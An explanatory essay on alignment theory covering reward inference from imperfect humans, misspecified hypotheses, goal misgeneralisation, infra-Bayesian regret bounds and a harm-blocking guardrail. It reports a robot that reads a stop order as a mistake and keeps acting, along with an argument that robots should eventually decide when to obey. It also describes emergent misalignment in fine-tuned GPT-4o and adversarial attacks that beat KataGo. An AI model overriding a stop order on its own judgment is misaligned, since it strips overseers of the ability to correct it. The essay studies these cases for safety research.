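Here D is the KL divergence from the person's actual behaviour to the model's prediction for someone with the same wants. KL divergence is a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The constant c measures how sharply the data distinguish between different wants.

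Suppose the office worker's true difference in utility is +0.85, so the model predicts soup 70 per cent of the time. Then D is about 0.34, and c is 0.21 over the relevant range. The bound allows a squared error of about 3.2, and the actual squared error is about 2.9. The bound therefore holds, but it permits a reversed preference because the model was already badly wrong.

The bound can also be very loose when the model is nearly right. Hong and colleagues show that D grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount rate. But with two actions, rewards of at most one, and discount rates of 0.95 and 0.96, their limit on D is 20, almost 60 times the gap for the office worker. The limit falls to 0.01 only if the two rates differ by no more than about 0.000005.

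Their experimental results look much better than this. The experiments used three small grid maps, where the AI had to infer how much a person valued reaching a goal. Each map had lava traps and a nearer stopping point worth one unit, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of going astray. The simulated people either underestimated that chance or were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew more slowly than the error in the AI's model of the person.

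Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The AI had to infer the pad's position from a policy that imitated the players. As the researchers moved the AI's model of the player from near-perfect play towards this policy, its estimate of the position steadily improved.

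This is encouraging, but the AI had to infer only a single number in each experiment. In the game, the researchers also improved the model by mixing in the human policy itself, which an AI would not normally have. Hong and colleagues mention a simple navigation problem in which their condition fails.

The two groups disagree partly because they measure error differently. Suppose someone chooses A over B 50.1 per cent of the time, and the AI mistakenly puts the figure at 49.9 per cent. The error is negligible by Hong and colleagues' measure, because the person hardly cares which option they get, but as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's, because the ranking is reversed. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data single out one reward function, which excludes the bonuses and payments that cancel.

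The better measure depends on what the AI will do. If it chooses lunch for someone who is nearly indifferent between the options, that person loses almost nothing when it errs. But an AI that plans in new situations may find one where a small error has large consequences. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such situations exist, so they bound the error in the reward parameters instead of the harm from acting on them.

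Other experiments suggest that people's irrationality is less of a problem than false assumptions about it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared an AI that knew what kind of irrational person it was watching with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption did much more harm than a change in the kind of irrationality. In one grid example, a person who can't see more than four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward and misses a better one further away. An AI that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. An AI with a correct model would attribute the choice to short-sightedness and learn little about the distant reward.

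### When an AI stops deferring

If an AI is wrong about what people want, they can still tell it to stop. But an AI that treats the order as evidence about what they want will interpret it using the same model of them that it used to make the wrong inference.

Suppose a robot is 95 per cent sure that its plan is good, and its owner tells it to stop. If the owner gives the right order 99 per cent of the time, the probability that the plan is good falls to

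$$\frac{0.95\times0.01}{0.95\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx0.16$$

and the robot should stop. If the robot believes that the owner is right only 90 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.68. Should a good plan gain as much as a bad one loses, the robot will carry on.

The result is worse if the robot's hypotheses leave out something its owner cares about. Suppose the robot is about to knock over a vase the owner values, but every reward function it considers ignores vases and rates the plan as good. The robot is then certain that the plan is good, and an order to stop can't change that, so it can only interpret the order as a mistake. If it is also learning how reliable its owner is, each further protest lowers its estimate of that reliability.

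*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this trade-off between obeying people and acting on an estimate of their preferences. It finds that a robot is less obedient than it should be if its model lacks some of the features its owner cares about, and that adding irrelevant features makes it more obedient. It therefore recommends a more complex model if designers want the robot to err on the side of obedience.

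That advice makes sense because a robot that considers more things its owner might want has more reasons to take an order seriously. The ambiguity that makes people's wants hard to infer is useful here. But the robot still needs a roughly correct idea of how people's orders depend on their wants, and nobody can list in advance everything an owner might care about.

Designers could also make the robot always obey. Milli and colleagues object that it could then never do better than the person directing it. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, because a robot with a perfect model of that person can always do better than a blindly obedient one. But no robot will have a perfect model, so their argument supports keeping obedience as a safeguard at least as much as it supports eventually giving it up.

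### How Kosoy hopes to find a user's values

Kosoy's proposed protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, takes a different approach from models of noisy choice. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she defines superimitation as pursuing the same goals as another agent but significantly more effectively. (She has since renamed the protocol Computational Superimitation.) In the simplest version, the AI would:

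1. find all the agents that exist according to each of its hypotheses about the universe
2. identify the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one
3. infer the user's utility function
4. choose the policy with the highest expected utility over all remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of the user in each

To find the agents, the AI would use infra-Bayesian physicalism to work out which programs the universe is running. It would then use Kosoy's measure of agency to determine which of those programs pursue goals.

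The AI would identify the user by looking at cause and effect. Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with one person, who can read everything it writes and whom it watches through a camera. During this early period, the AI and the user influence each other more quickly and directly than the AI and any other agent do. The designers would have to make sure that no other agent was in the room and choose the right threshold for what counts as an agent.

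The AI would infer goals only from the user as they were before it began to influence them. Otherwise, it would have a reason to change the user into someone easier to satisfy. The protocol also treats the user as a program, so the AI could in principle consider what the user would do in situations that never happen. Kosoy speculates that some of a person's thoughts might count as behaviour too. For the office worker, that could include annoyance at finding salad again, which distinguishes a slip from a preference much better than the orders do.

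The protocol assumes a good deal about the user, starting with the assumption that the user has something close to a utility function. Kosoy thinks the common objection, that people are too incoherent to have one, is confused. She argues that when we ask whether an AI is good for us, we already assume that we have values for it to serve. She compares this with the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though it isn't perfectly well defined, since nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

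This is a good reply to the claim that people have no values at all, but a weaker one when a person has several incompatible values. Someone who wants to smoke tonight and will regret it tomorrow has no single obvious utility function for the AI to find. Kosoy allows that she may have to extend the theory for people whose preferences conflict or change over time, though she thinks the different parts of a person might act as one agent.

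Kosoy attributes irrational behaviour to limited computing power or information, to errors that disappear in an idealized limit, and to noise that isn't part of a person's thinking. The lunch orders fit this account fairly well, since the worker has little attention to spare. But the AI has to recognize which parts of a person's behaviour are errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann locate the difficulty there.

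Kosoy expects the AI to infer the user's utility function more or less perfectly only if the user is an ideal agent, but an ideal agent doesn't need an imitator that pursues its goals more effectively. For any other user, a mistake about the goal could cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy hopes faster computing will give the AI a large enough advantage, but nobody has yet shown when the benefit would outweigh the error.

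Finally, the protocol depends on what the user believes. Kosoy calls an AI aligned if it maximizes the user's expected utility, judged by the user's own beliefs. This allows the AI to do better than the user by gathering more evidence, but the two should start from similar priors. Evidence can make up for different priors, but it may come too late where there are traps. Kosoy also hasn't settled whether people reason like physicalist agents or like ordinary ones. She describes the whole protocol as informal and speculative, and gives priority to the general theory.

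### Whether people are harder to model than the world

Ingrid could refuse Omega's bets without assuming how Omega would behave, because she knew what counted as a loss. An AI that is still learning which meal a worker prefers doesn't know this. Suppose it assumes only that the worker, who is sometimes careless, orders the preferred meal on between 20 and 100 per cent of days. If the worker orders soup on 30 per cent of days, either meal could be the preferred one, so planning for the worst case gives the AI no reason to choose one over the other. If the AI instead assumes a minimum of 40 per cent, it rules out a preference for soup and becomes wrongly certain that the worker prefers the other meal. Its conclusion therefore depends on the minimum it assumes, which it can't learn from the orders alone.

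Feedback doesn't correct the error either. A wrong model of the environment leads to disappointing results that the agent can measure. An agent that kept running averages, for example, would soon notice that Omega was taking its money. But a wrong model of the human can distort the measurement itself. The AI that orders salad sees no loss, because it judges the result by the reward function it inferred.

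An AI can learn about people by asking them, which it can't do with the rest of the environment. If the worker answers questions correctly nine times in ten, a single answer of "soup" favours soup by nine to one. That would be enough for an AI that was still uncertain. But an AI that has already watched a hundred lunches and puts the odds at 500 trillion to one for salad would need 16 such answers in a row before it favoured soup. Asking helps most if the AI allows for errors in its human model before it collects the data.

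On balance, wrong hypotheses are more dangerous when they are about what people want, because an AI can become more capable and better at prediction without correcting them. This strengthens the case that a theory of alignment must handle non-realizability, but it doesn't make non-realizability the central obstacle. Even if an AI's hypotheses included the correct explanation of the worker, the AI would still need a reason to prefer it to the others that predict the same lunches.

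## Whether observed failures come from missing hypotheses or from choosing the wrong one

An AI can have the correct explanation of the office worker's lunches among its hypotheses and still settle on a wrong one. Similarly, when a trained neural network misbehaves, there may have been no setting of its weights that would produce the right behaviour, which is non-realizability, or a suitable setting may have existed and training found a different one. If most observed failures are of the second kind, a theory of alignment needs above all to explain how training selects among hypotheses.

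### Retraining as a test

Researchers can often tell whether a network lacked the right hypothesis or chose the wrong one by keeping its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and units) and retraining it on more or different data. If it then behaves well, some setting of the weights produces good behaviour. That setting was also possible the first time, so the right hypothesis was available. Laplace's rule would fail this test on the alternating coin. Its forecast depends only on how many heads and tails have come up, so it can't learn from any training sequence that tails follows heads.

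What a network learns can vary even when the data stays the same. AISI notes that training runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions, with some networks memorizing their examples and others generalizing, which means both solutions are in the hypothesis class.

A failed retraining is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because a network may be able to represent a function that training can't find in any reasonable time, as with parity functions of many bits. But a success covers only the situations the researchers tested, and the network may have learned the new cases without learning the rule behind them. If the researchers also made the network larger or let it compute for longer before answering, the improvement may not come from the new data. Even a network that handles every test case may contain no exact description of its world, so the test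 can't show that a setting is realizable in the strict sense.

### When the training data can't decide

In the standard example of a selection failure, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully. Agents trained with the coin placed at random in a small share of levels missed it much less often. The original agents could therefore have learned the goal of getting the coin.

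The CoinRun agents failed because of underspecification. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, and more levels of the same kind would still have rewarded both equally.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that this is a general problem for alignment, because networks that do equally well on the training data can compute their answers in fundamentally different ways. Tests that resemble the training data won't reveal the difference. Most current alignment methods, such as fine-tuning on good examples or on human preferences, work by changing the data, so they influence what the network computes only indirectly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that understanding how data shape a network's internal structure is central to alignment. The lack of that understanding is therefore another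 candidate for the central obstacle, besides non-realizability.

They also describe how training could miss the intended behaviour even if the data do single it out. Suppose one solution is a shortcut that follows the developers' specification on most inputs, and another is the intended behaviour, which fits the data slightly better but is more complex. Let a be the difference in their average error per example and b the difference in their complexity. Singular learning theory measures complexity by how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from the solution. For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the shortcut is roughly

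$$b\ln n-a\,n$$

With a = 0.001 and b = 10, this is about 58 after 50,000 examples, so the learner assigns almost all its probability to the shortcut. After 200,000 examples, the value is about −78, and almost all the probability is on the intended behaviour. The switch happens at about 117,000 examples. Until then, the learner favours the shortcut because it is simpler, even though the intended behaviour is in the hypothesis class and fits best.

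The formula describes Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by a different method. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite evidence that it still applies from an experiment in which small transformers moved towards a simple solution before settling on a more complex one. The simple solution generalized, while the complex one had memorized its examples. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the intended behaviour is the simple one.

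### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It learned mainly by playing against itself.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo far stronger than the best professionals. With ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The opponent loses to human amateurs, and training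 it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

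David Wu, who created KataGo, offers an explanation in the comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of the network passes information only between neighbouring points. A natural way to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties. This works if the stones form a line or a branching tree. On a ring, the total can keep circulating and include the same liberties repeatedly, so a group that is about to die looks safe. A correct method would use more of the network and be harder to learn. Wu guesses that large rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand, too few for training to favour the correct method. He was more than 70 per cent confident that this explanation is broadly right.

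KataGo's developers then ran something close to the retraining test by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with such rings. Wang and colleagues found that the original attacker did steadily worse against later networks of the same size, until it lost all 50 games against one of them. So the network could learn to beat this attacker. But after further training, the attacker used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47 per cent of 400 games against that same network, which now used 4,096 search steps.

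*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was the method KataGo's developers already used, by then with more positions and much more training. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then training the attacker to find a new weakness. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, in case limits on passing information between points on the board caused the weakness.

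| Defence | Attacker | Search steps per move by the defender | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same separate attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

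The defences helped somewhat. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, and the separate attack nearly stopped working once KataGo searched longer. But new attackers kept finding rings that it misjudged, although people find these variations about equally easy to defend against. The transformer's losses suggest that the original type of network isn't the cause, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a deeper transformer would do better. They suspect that the cause is self-play. An opponent with the same weakness is unlikely to exploit it, so the positions that could correct it rarely come up.

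Both kinds of failure seem to be present here. Perfect play is surely outside KataGo's class, because nobody can compute it for a game this complex, and Wang and colleagues expected some weakness for that reason. KataGo's search also uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves, so it barely accounts for an opponent who plays as strangely as the attacker. But handling rings sensibly doesn't require perfect play, since amateurs can do it, and KataGo learned to defend against each particular attack, which points to choosing the wrong hypothesis rather than lacking the right one. The retraining test can't show whether any setting of the weights handles every ring. Wu comments under *Beyond the Board*, a post about these defences, that the number of different fights involving rings is exponentially large, and that too little of what KataGo learns from ordinary fights carries over to them.

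Another attack that Tseng and colleagues discovered looks more clearly like a selection failure. KataGo gives away two stones in a shape that is usually harmless, but a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from taking a stone back. This attacker won 91 per cent of games against KataGo with 512 search steps. The network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids, but Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same whichever version of the rule is in force. The rule rarely affects the result of a normal game, so training apparently did little to reward the network for using that part of its input.

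In *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* (February 2023), Kosoy took the attack by Wang and colleagues as some evidence that deep learning still lacks something important. She noted that the only known protection was to let the AI play many games against the attacker, after which someone could find a different attack, whereas a professional probably wouldn't fall for the same trick twice. A fair objection in the discussion was that nobody can play a champion millions of times and wipe the champion's memory after each game, so people may have similar undiscovered weaknesses. Kosoy criticizes the programs for recovering too slowly from a mistake, and an agent can be slow to recover whether or not its hypothesis class contains the truth. Her post doesn't mention non-realizability.

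### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a selection problem in a setting that, unlike Go, has no opponent looking for mistakes. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws, ignoring the planets' small pull on each other, and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. The transformer predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems it had never seen.

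They then fine-tuned the network on a small set of examples of the force on a planet at points along its path. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have generalized correctly from these examples. This network predicted the forces poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense. Across many solar systems, it behaved as if a different law of gravity applied to each portion of the data.

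Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test. In the board game Othello, for example, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. They give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a few labelled games, and check its predictions for other games. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the network has learned to track the board, it should make the same prediction for games with the same board, and often make different predictions for games with different boards. Both measurements are necessary because a network that always predicts 0 would score perfectly on the first.

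The Othello networks often treated different boards alike if the same moves were legal next. That is enough for predicting a legal move, which was their training task, but it loses information that other tasks need. Networks that scored better on the test also did better when fine-tuned on tasks that depend on the whole board.

The orbit network could probably have represented Newton's law. The force between a planet and its sun follows a short formula, and large networks can approximate far more complicated functions. The simulated orbits also follow that law exactly. But the network didn't need the law to predict orbits. Johannes Kepler predicted them very accurately from geometric patterns, such as their elliptical shape, before Newton explained them. Training rewarded only prediction, which gave little advantage to Newton's law over a collection of such patterns.

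The small set of forces was meant to show how the network extends what it knows, not whether it could ever learn forces, so this isn't quite the retraining test. More data of the same kind doesn't seem to fix the failure either. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up about how a network's built-in preferences guide what it learns, notes that even a transformer the size of GPT-2, an early language model, failed to learn the law when trained on as many as 20 billion tokens (small units of data).

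### Good behaviour that training removes

With language models, the evidence for selection can be even more direct, because a model may behave well before the training that makes it behave badly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

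The original model had answered the same questions acceptably with the same architecture, so acceptable answers were within its hypothesis class. The flawed code alone doesn't explain the change, because when the requests said that the insecure code was for a class on computer security, the model learned to write such code without becoming hostile elsewhere. Researchers at OpenAI later found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

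The harder question is why training on a narrow task had such broad effects. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and confined the effects to medicine, but only by adding a penalty for changing the models' behaviour on other subjects. A narrow solution therefore existed, but without the penalty, training led to the broad one, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights.

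Failures at the largest companies are harder to classify from outside. For example, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, but outsiders couldn't tell from the reports which kind of failure was involved.

### What Kosoy can reply

Kosoy could accept that most of these failures come from choosing the wrong hypothesis and still maintain that non-realizability is the central obstacle. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues observe that nobody believes an image network learns the exact probability distribution of its pictures. If the same holds for every large network, training always selects among hypotheses that are wrong to some degree. A theory of selection then has to cover how badly the chosen hypothesis can do, without assuming that any of them is exactly right.

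A small calculation based on the Go example shows why this matters. Suppose that a learner has two rules for forecasting who will win. The simple rule gives the actual winner a probability of 0.99 in ordinary positions but only 0.01 when a large ring decides the game. The careful rule gives the actual winner 0.98 everywhere. Bayesian reweighting favours the rule with the lower average value of −ln(probability). If rings decide a share s of the positions, the simple rule wins when

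$$(1-s)(0.01005)+s(4.605)<0.0202$$

This holds as long as s is below about 0.22 per cent. If rings decide one position in a thousand, more data only make the learner more certain of the simple rule, and after 10,000 positions the odds are about 10²⁴ to one in its favour. At three in a thousand, the learner ends up with the careful rule.

If the class also contains a rule that always gives the actual winner a probability of one, that rule beats both of the others with enough data, whatever the value of s. The learner can therefore find the truth when it is in the class, even if the training data contain few rings. Without the true rule, the mix of training data determines which error the learner makes, and an attacker can present a different mix afterwards. A guarantee about the selected rule must therefore cover the case where every rule is wrong. This is a good argument that a theory of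 alignment has to handle non-realizability, even if developers notice the selection problem first.

The benefit of including the true hypothesis doesn't make non-realizability the central obstacle, because that hypothesis wins only if it can be distinguished from its rivals using the data. In CoinRun, the intended goal and the wrong one both fitted every training level perfectly. An exact hypothesis therefore had no advantage, and a guarantee that only tolerated inexact hypotheses wouldn't have helped either.

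Kosoy's worst-case rule might still help the agent in CoinRun. If the agent considered both goals and judged each plan by the goal it served worse, it would pick up the coin and then continue to the end of the level, wherever the game allowed both. But ordinary training produces a single network, not a list of all the goals that fit the data. Someone would first have to find a way to make the agent keep the goal that its training did not favor.

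## Whether a theory can drop the assumption and still guarantee anything

An AI that stores its hypotheses in an explicit list can keep one that its training didn't favour. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) designed a safety check around such a list. Before an AI acts, their guardrail uses the most cautious theory of the world that is still plausible to estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. They prove that the estimate is unlikely ever to fall below the true probability of harm. This guarantee is close to what people want from a theory of alignment, but the proof assumes realizability.

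### A guardrail that needs the truth on its list

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee whose members all explain the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and the others may outvote that member. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the true probability can't be higher.

Real theories differ in plausibility, so the guardrail ranks them by their weight after the data seen so far. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the chance of failure that the developers accept. If

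$$\alpha<\delta w$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the list forever, even if the source of the data keeps changing.

The proof depends on the prior through the reciprocal of the true theory's weight. The reciprocal starts at 1/w and never grows on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. If w is one in a thousand and δ is 5 per cent, then with a probability of at least 95 per cent the true theory's weight stays above 0.00005, and any α below 0.00005 keeps the theory on the list. If w is zero, no positive α is small enough, so the guarantee fails.

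When the true theory is missing and the data are drawn independently from one fixed source, Bengio and colleagues substitute the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy (KL divergence), on which the weight then gathers. But the closest theory can badly understate a rare danger. Suppose a delivery robot has an accident on 1 per cent of its trips along ordinary streets and on 50 per cent of its trips down one steep street, which it uses once in a thousand trips. Its guardrail has two theories, one that the risk is 1 per cent everywhere and one that it is 2 per cent everywhere. The first is closer to the truth, with a relative entropy of about 0.0016 against 0.0044, so it ends up with nearly all the weight. Even if the guardrail keeps both theories, its estimate of the risk on the steep street is at most 2 per cent. If its threshold is 5 per cent, it allows the robot down that street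 however much data it has.

Even when the true theory is on the list, the guarantee can require so much caution that the agent achieves little. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten actions, where a hidden string of ten binary digits determines the average rewards and a reward above a threshold sets off a fatal explosion. There are 1,024 possible strings, all initially equally likely, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little reward. When α was close to one, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories' estimates. In a richer class, the true theory might take 1,000 bits to describe and have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The list would then have to be long enough to include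 very implausible theories, some of which will predict harm from nearly any action.

A long list of theories does give some protection against tampering with the records of harm. One theory may predict whether harm occurs, and another whether somebody records it. The two make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so the data can't separate them, but a small enough α keeps both on the list. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

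Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem whether similar bounds could rest on partial explanations, since a full theory of the evidence will usually be too large to compute with. That might remove the need to give weight to a single correct model of everything. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want something similar in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose giving AI systems a formal safety specification, a model of the world, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. The proof is only as good as the model, so they want the model to cover Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability, and to overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible.

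One of their examples shows why. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, and then the estimate no longer holds. A model that allows for any plausible style of driving would remain true.

### Assuming nothing at all

In simple cases, a theory can drop the assumption completely. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) reviews a classical result about slot machines whose payouts an opponent sets anew each round, using everything that has happened so far. With K machines and n rounds, an agent that randomizes in the right way can keep its regret to the order of √(Kn), about as low as when the machines have fixed chances. The agent has no hypotheses about the machines, so the guarantee doesn't depend on any hypothesis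 being true.

This works partly because regret here compares the agent only with the best single machine, given the payouts the opponent actually set, and ignores how the opponent would have reacted to different choices. In any round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. An agent with low regret of this kind therefore learns to defect. Against tit-for-tat, it ends up earning one coin per round, although steady cooperation would have earned three.

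Treating whole policies as the options, instead of single moves, gives a weak guarantee because there are so many policies. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that the regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. If a policy consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, there are about 1.1 trillion possible policies, and the bound is larger than the total reward until the agent has played about that many rounds. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a family of reinforcement learning problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. An agent that acts over many steps therefore needs some assumption about how its environment responds.

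### What a partly specified hypothesis guarantees

Kosoy and her co-authors weaken the assumption instead of dropping it. In their framework, a hypothesis h assigns to each action x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. The world satisfies h if, in every round and whatever has happened before, the actual distribution of the outcome lies in the set for the chosen action. Within that limit, an opponent can choose the distribution and change it at will. If r(x,y) is the reward for action x and outcome y, the most that the agent can secure by knowing h is

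$$V_h=\max_x\;\min_{P\in h(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The agent doesn't know which hypotheses in its class are true. A regret bound guarantees that if the world satisfies h, then over T rounds

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\right]\;\ge\;T\,V_h-R(T)$$

where R(T) grows more slowly than T. The average reward per round therefore approaches V_h or something better. If the world satisfies several hypotheses at once, the bound holds for each of them, so the agent secures the highest of their values.

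Suppose the left slot machine's chance of paying can change from pull to pull but never falls below 0.4, and the right one's never falls below 0.3. The guaranteed value is then 0.4 coins per pull. If R(T) is 10√T, the agent can expect at least 390,000 coins from a million pulls, even if the owner adjusts both machines to reduce its winnings.

The machine that pays on exactly every third pull is harder to handle, because its chance of paying on any single pull is either zero or one. A hypothesis about single pulls therefore has to allow every probability, and the value it guarantees is zero. If the designer instead treats three pulls in a row as one action, the hypothesis that each action brings exactly one coin is true, and it guarantees a third of a coin per pull. How much the agent can guarantee therefore depends on whether someone has found a useful way to define its actions and their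 outcomes.

### How such an agent learns, and how fast

A credal set gives no single probability to use in Bayesian reweighting, so the agent needs another method. Appel and Kosoy use an imaginary prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. The algorithm sets the market's odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor profits reliably whenever the odds are outside its credal set. Since no bettor's wealth can exceed the fixed total, the odds can't stay far outside that set for long.

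The error in one round is a squared distance between the market's forecast and the true hypothesis's credal set. With N hypotheses, the total error over all rounds is at most ln(2N/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 hypotheses and a δ of 1 per cent, the limit is about 12, however many rounds there are. This resembles the limit on wrong guesses for a Bayesian whose hypothesis class contains the truth, but here the true hypothesis can leave most of the world undescribed. A forecast can lie inside the true credal set and still predict more reward than the agent gets, so the market has one further bettor, who profits when its reward forecasts are too high.

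To act well, the agent must also either get roughly the reward its hypotheses predict or learn something that distinguishes them. Appel and Kosoy define a coefficient for how much the agent can lose while its observations barely distinguish the hypotheses. If the coefficient falls quickly enough as the hypotheses become harder to tell apart, and the agent can forecast well enough, its regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below one. If the coefficient falls too slowly, no algorithm can achieve this.

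The main results so far are these, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Result | Setting | Regret after T rounds | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Bandits with linear constraints | Of order √T, growing with Z² | No guarantee |
| Appel and Kosoy | Bandits with linear constraints | Of order √T, growing with Z | No guarantee |
| Appel and Kosoy | Reinforcement learning in episodes | H√(S³AT) | Not efficient |
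| Kosoy and Pathak | A special case of the linear bandits | Of order √T | Polynomial |

Bandits are problems like the slot machines, where every round offers the same choice. Z is the number of dimensions in the space of hypotheses. In the third row, T counts episodes, each of which has H steps, S possible situations and A possible actions. With ten steps, ten situations and five actions, the bound is about 707√T. If an episode is worth at most one coin, the bound exceeds the most the agent could have earned until it has played about 500,000 episodes.

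The bounds for linear bandits also get worse when a constraint almost touches the edge of the range of possible outcomes. Suppose the average outcome must lie in a disc of radius one, and the true hypothesis confines it to a line that touches the disc at a single point. If the agent misplaces the line by 0.0002 towards the centre, it will think the average outcome could be up to 0.02 away from that point, which is a hundred times the original error.

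All these results use plain credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements planning for finite problems with a more general kind of hypothesis, which adds an offset to each distribution. The merging theorem also has a counterpart for agents that only predict. If the truth satisfies one of a countable list of incomplete models, a suitable forecaster's predictions converge to that model, though in a weaker sense than Blackwell and Dubins proved for a complete model.

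### Realizability in a weaker form

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to give performance guarantees in general environments, which classical learning theory couldn't do. David Matolcsi judges the theory by that purpose in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. An obvious criticism by this standard is that the theory still assumes a kind of realizability. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that their class contains a true hypothesis, though it only partly specifies the environment.

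A reader asked Kosoy how an agent can justify assigning probabilities to hypotheses if the truth is outside its hypothesis class. She answered that the class probably contains a non-trivial coarsening of the truth, meaning a less detailed description that is still correct and useful, "which is the whole point". She suggested that one might build such a class by starting with a prior over all simple worlds, which no computer can use, and replacing each world with a coarser description that a computer can handle.

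The designer's class therefore no longer has to contain an exact description of the universe, only a correct partial one, which is much easier to provide. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a household robot can use ordinary probabilities to describe how objects move and sets of probabilities to describe the people around it, since their behaviour may depend on what the robot has done before.

A partial description can still be slightly false. If the left machine's chance of paying occasionally drops to 0.38, the hypothesis that it never falls below 0.4 is wrong, and the theorem gives no guarantee based on that hypothesis. The designer can guard against this by widening the set in advance. A hypothesis with a minimum of 0.35 is true, and using it lowers the guaranteed value by only 0.05 coins per pull. Appel and Kosoy do something similar in one proof, where they replace infinitely many hypotheses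 with finitely many "fattened" ones.

So the theory can have the safety margin that engineers rely on and that exact realizability doesn't allow. Appel and Kosoy complain that bounds for approximately correct models usually require the model to be good everywhere, whereas realistic approximations break down outside certain regions. A credal set can allow for this by being narrow in familiar situations and wide in strange ones. But somebody has to choose the margins before knowing the truth, and small margins add up over a long plan, just as small errors do.

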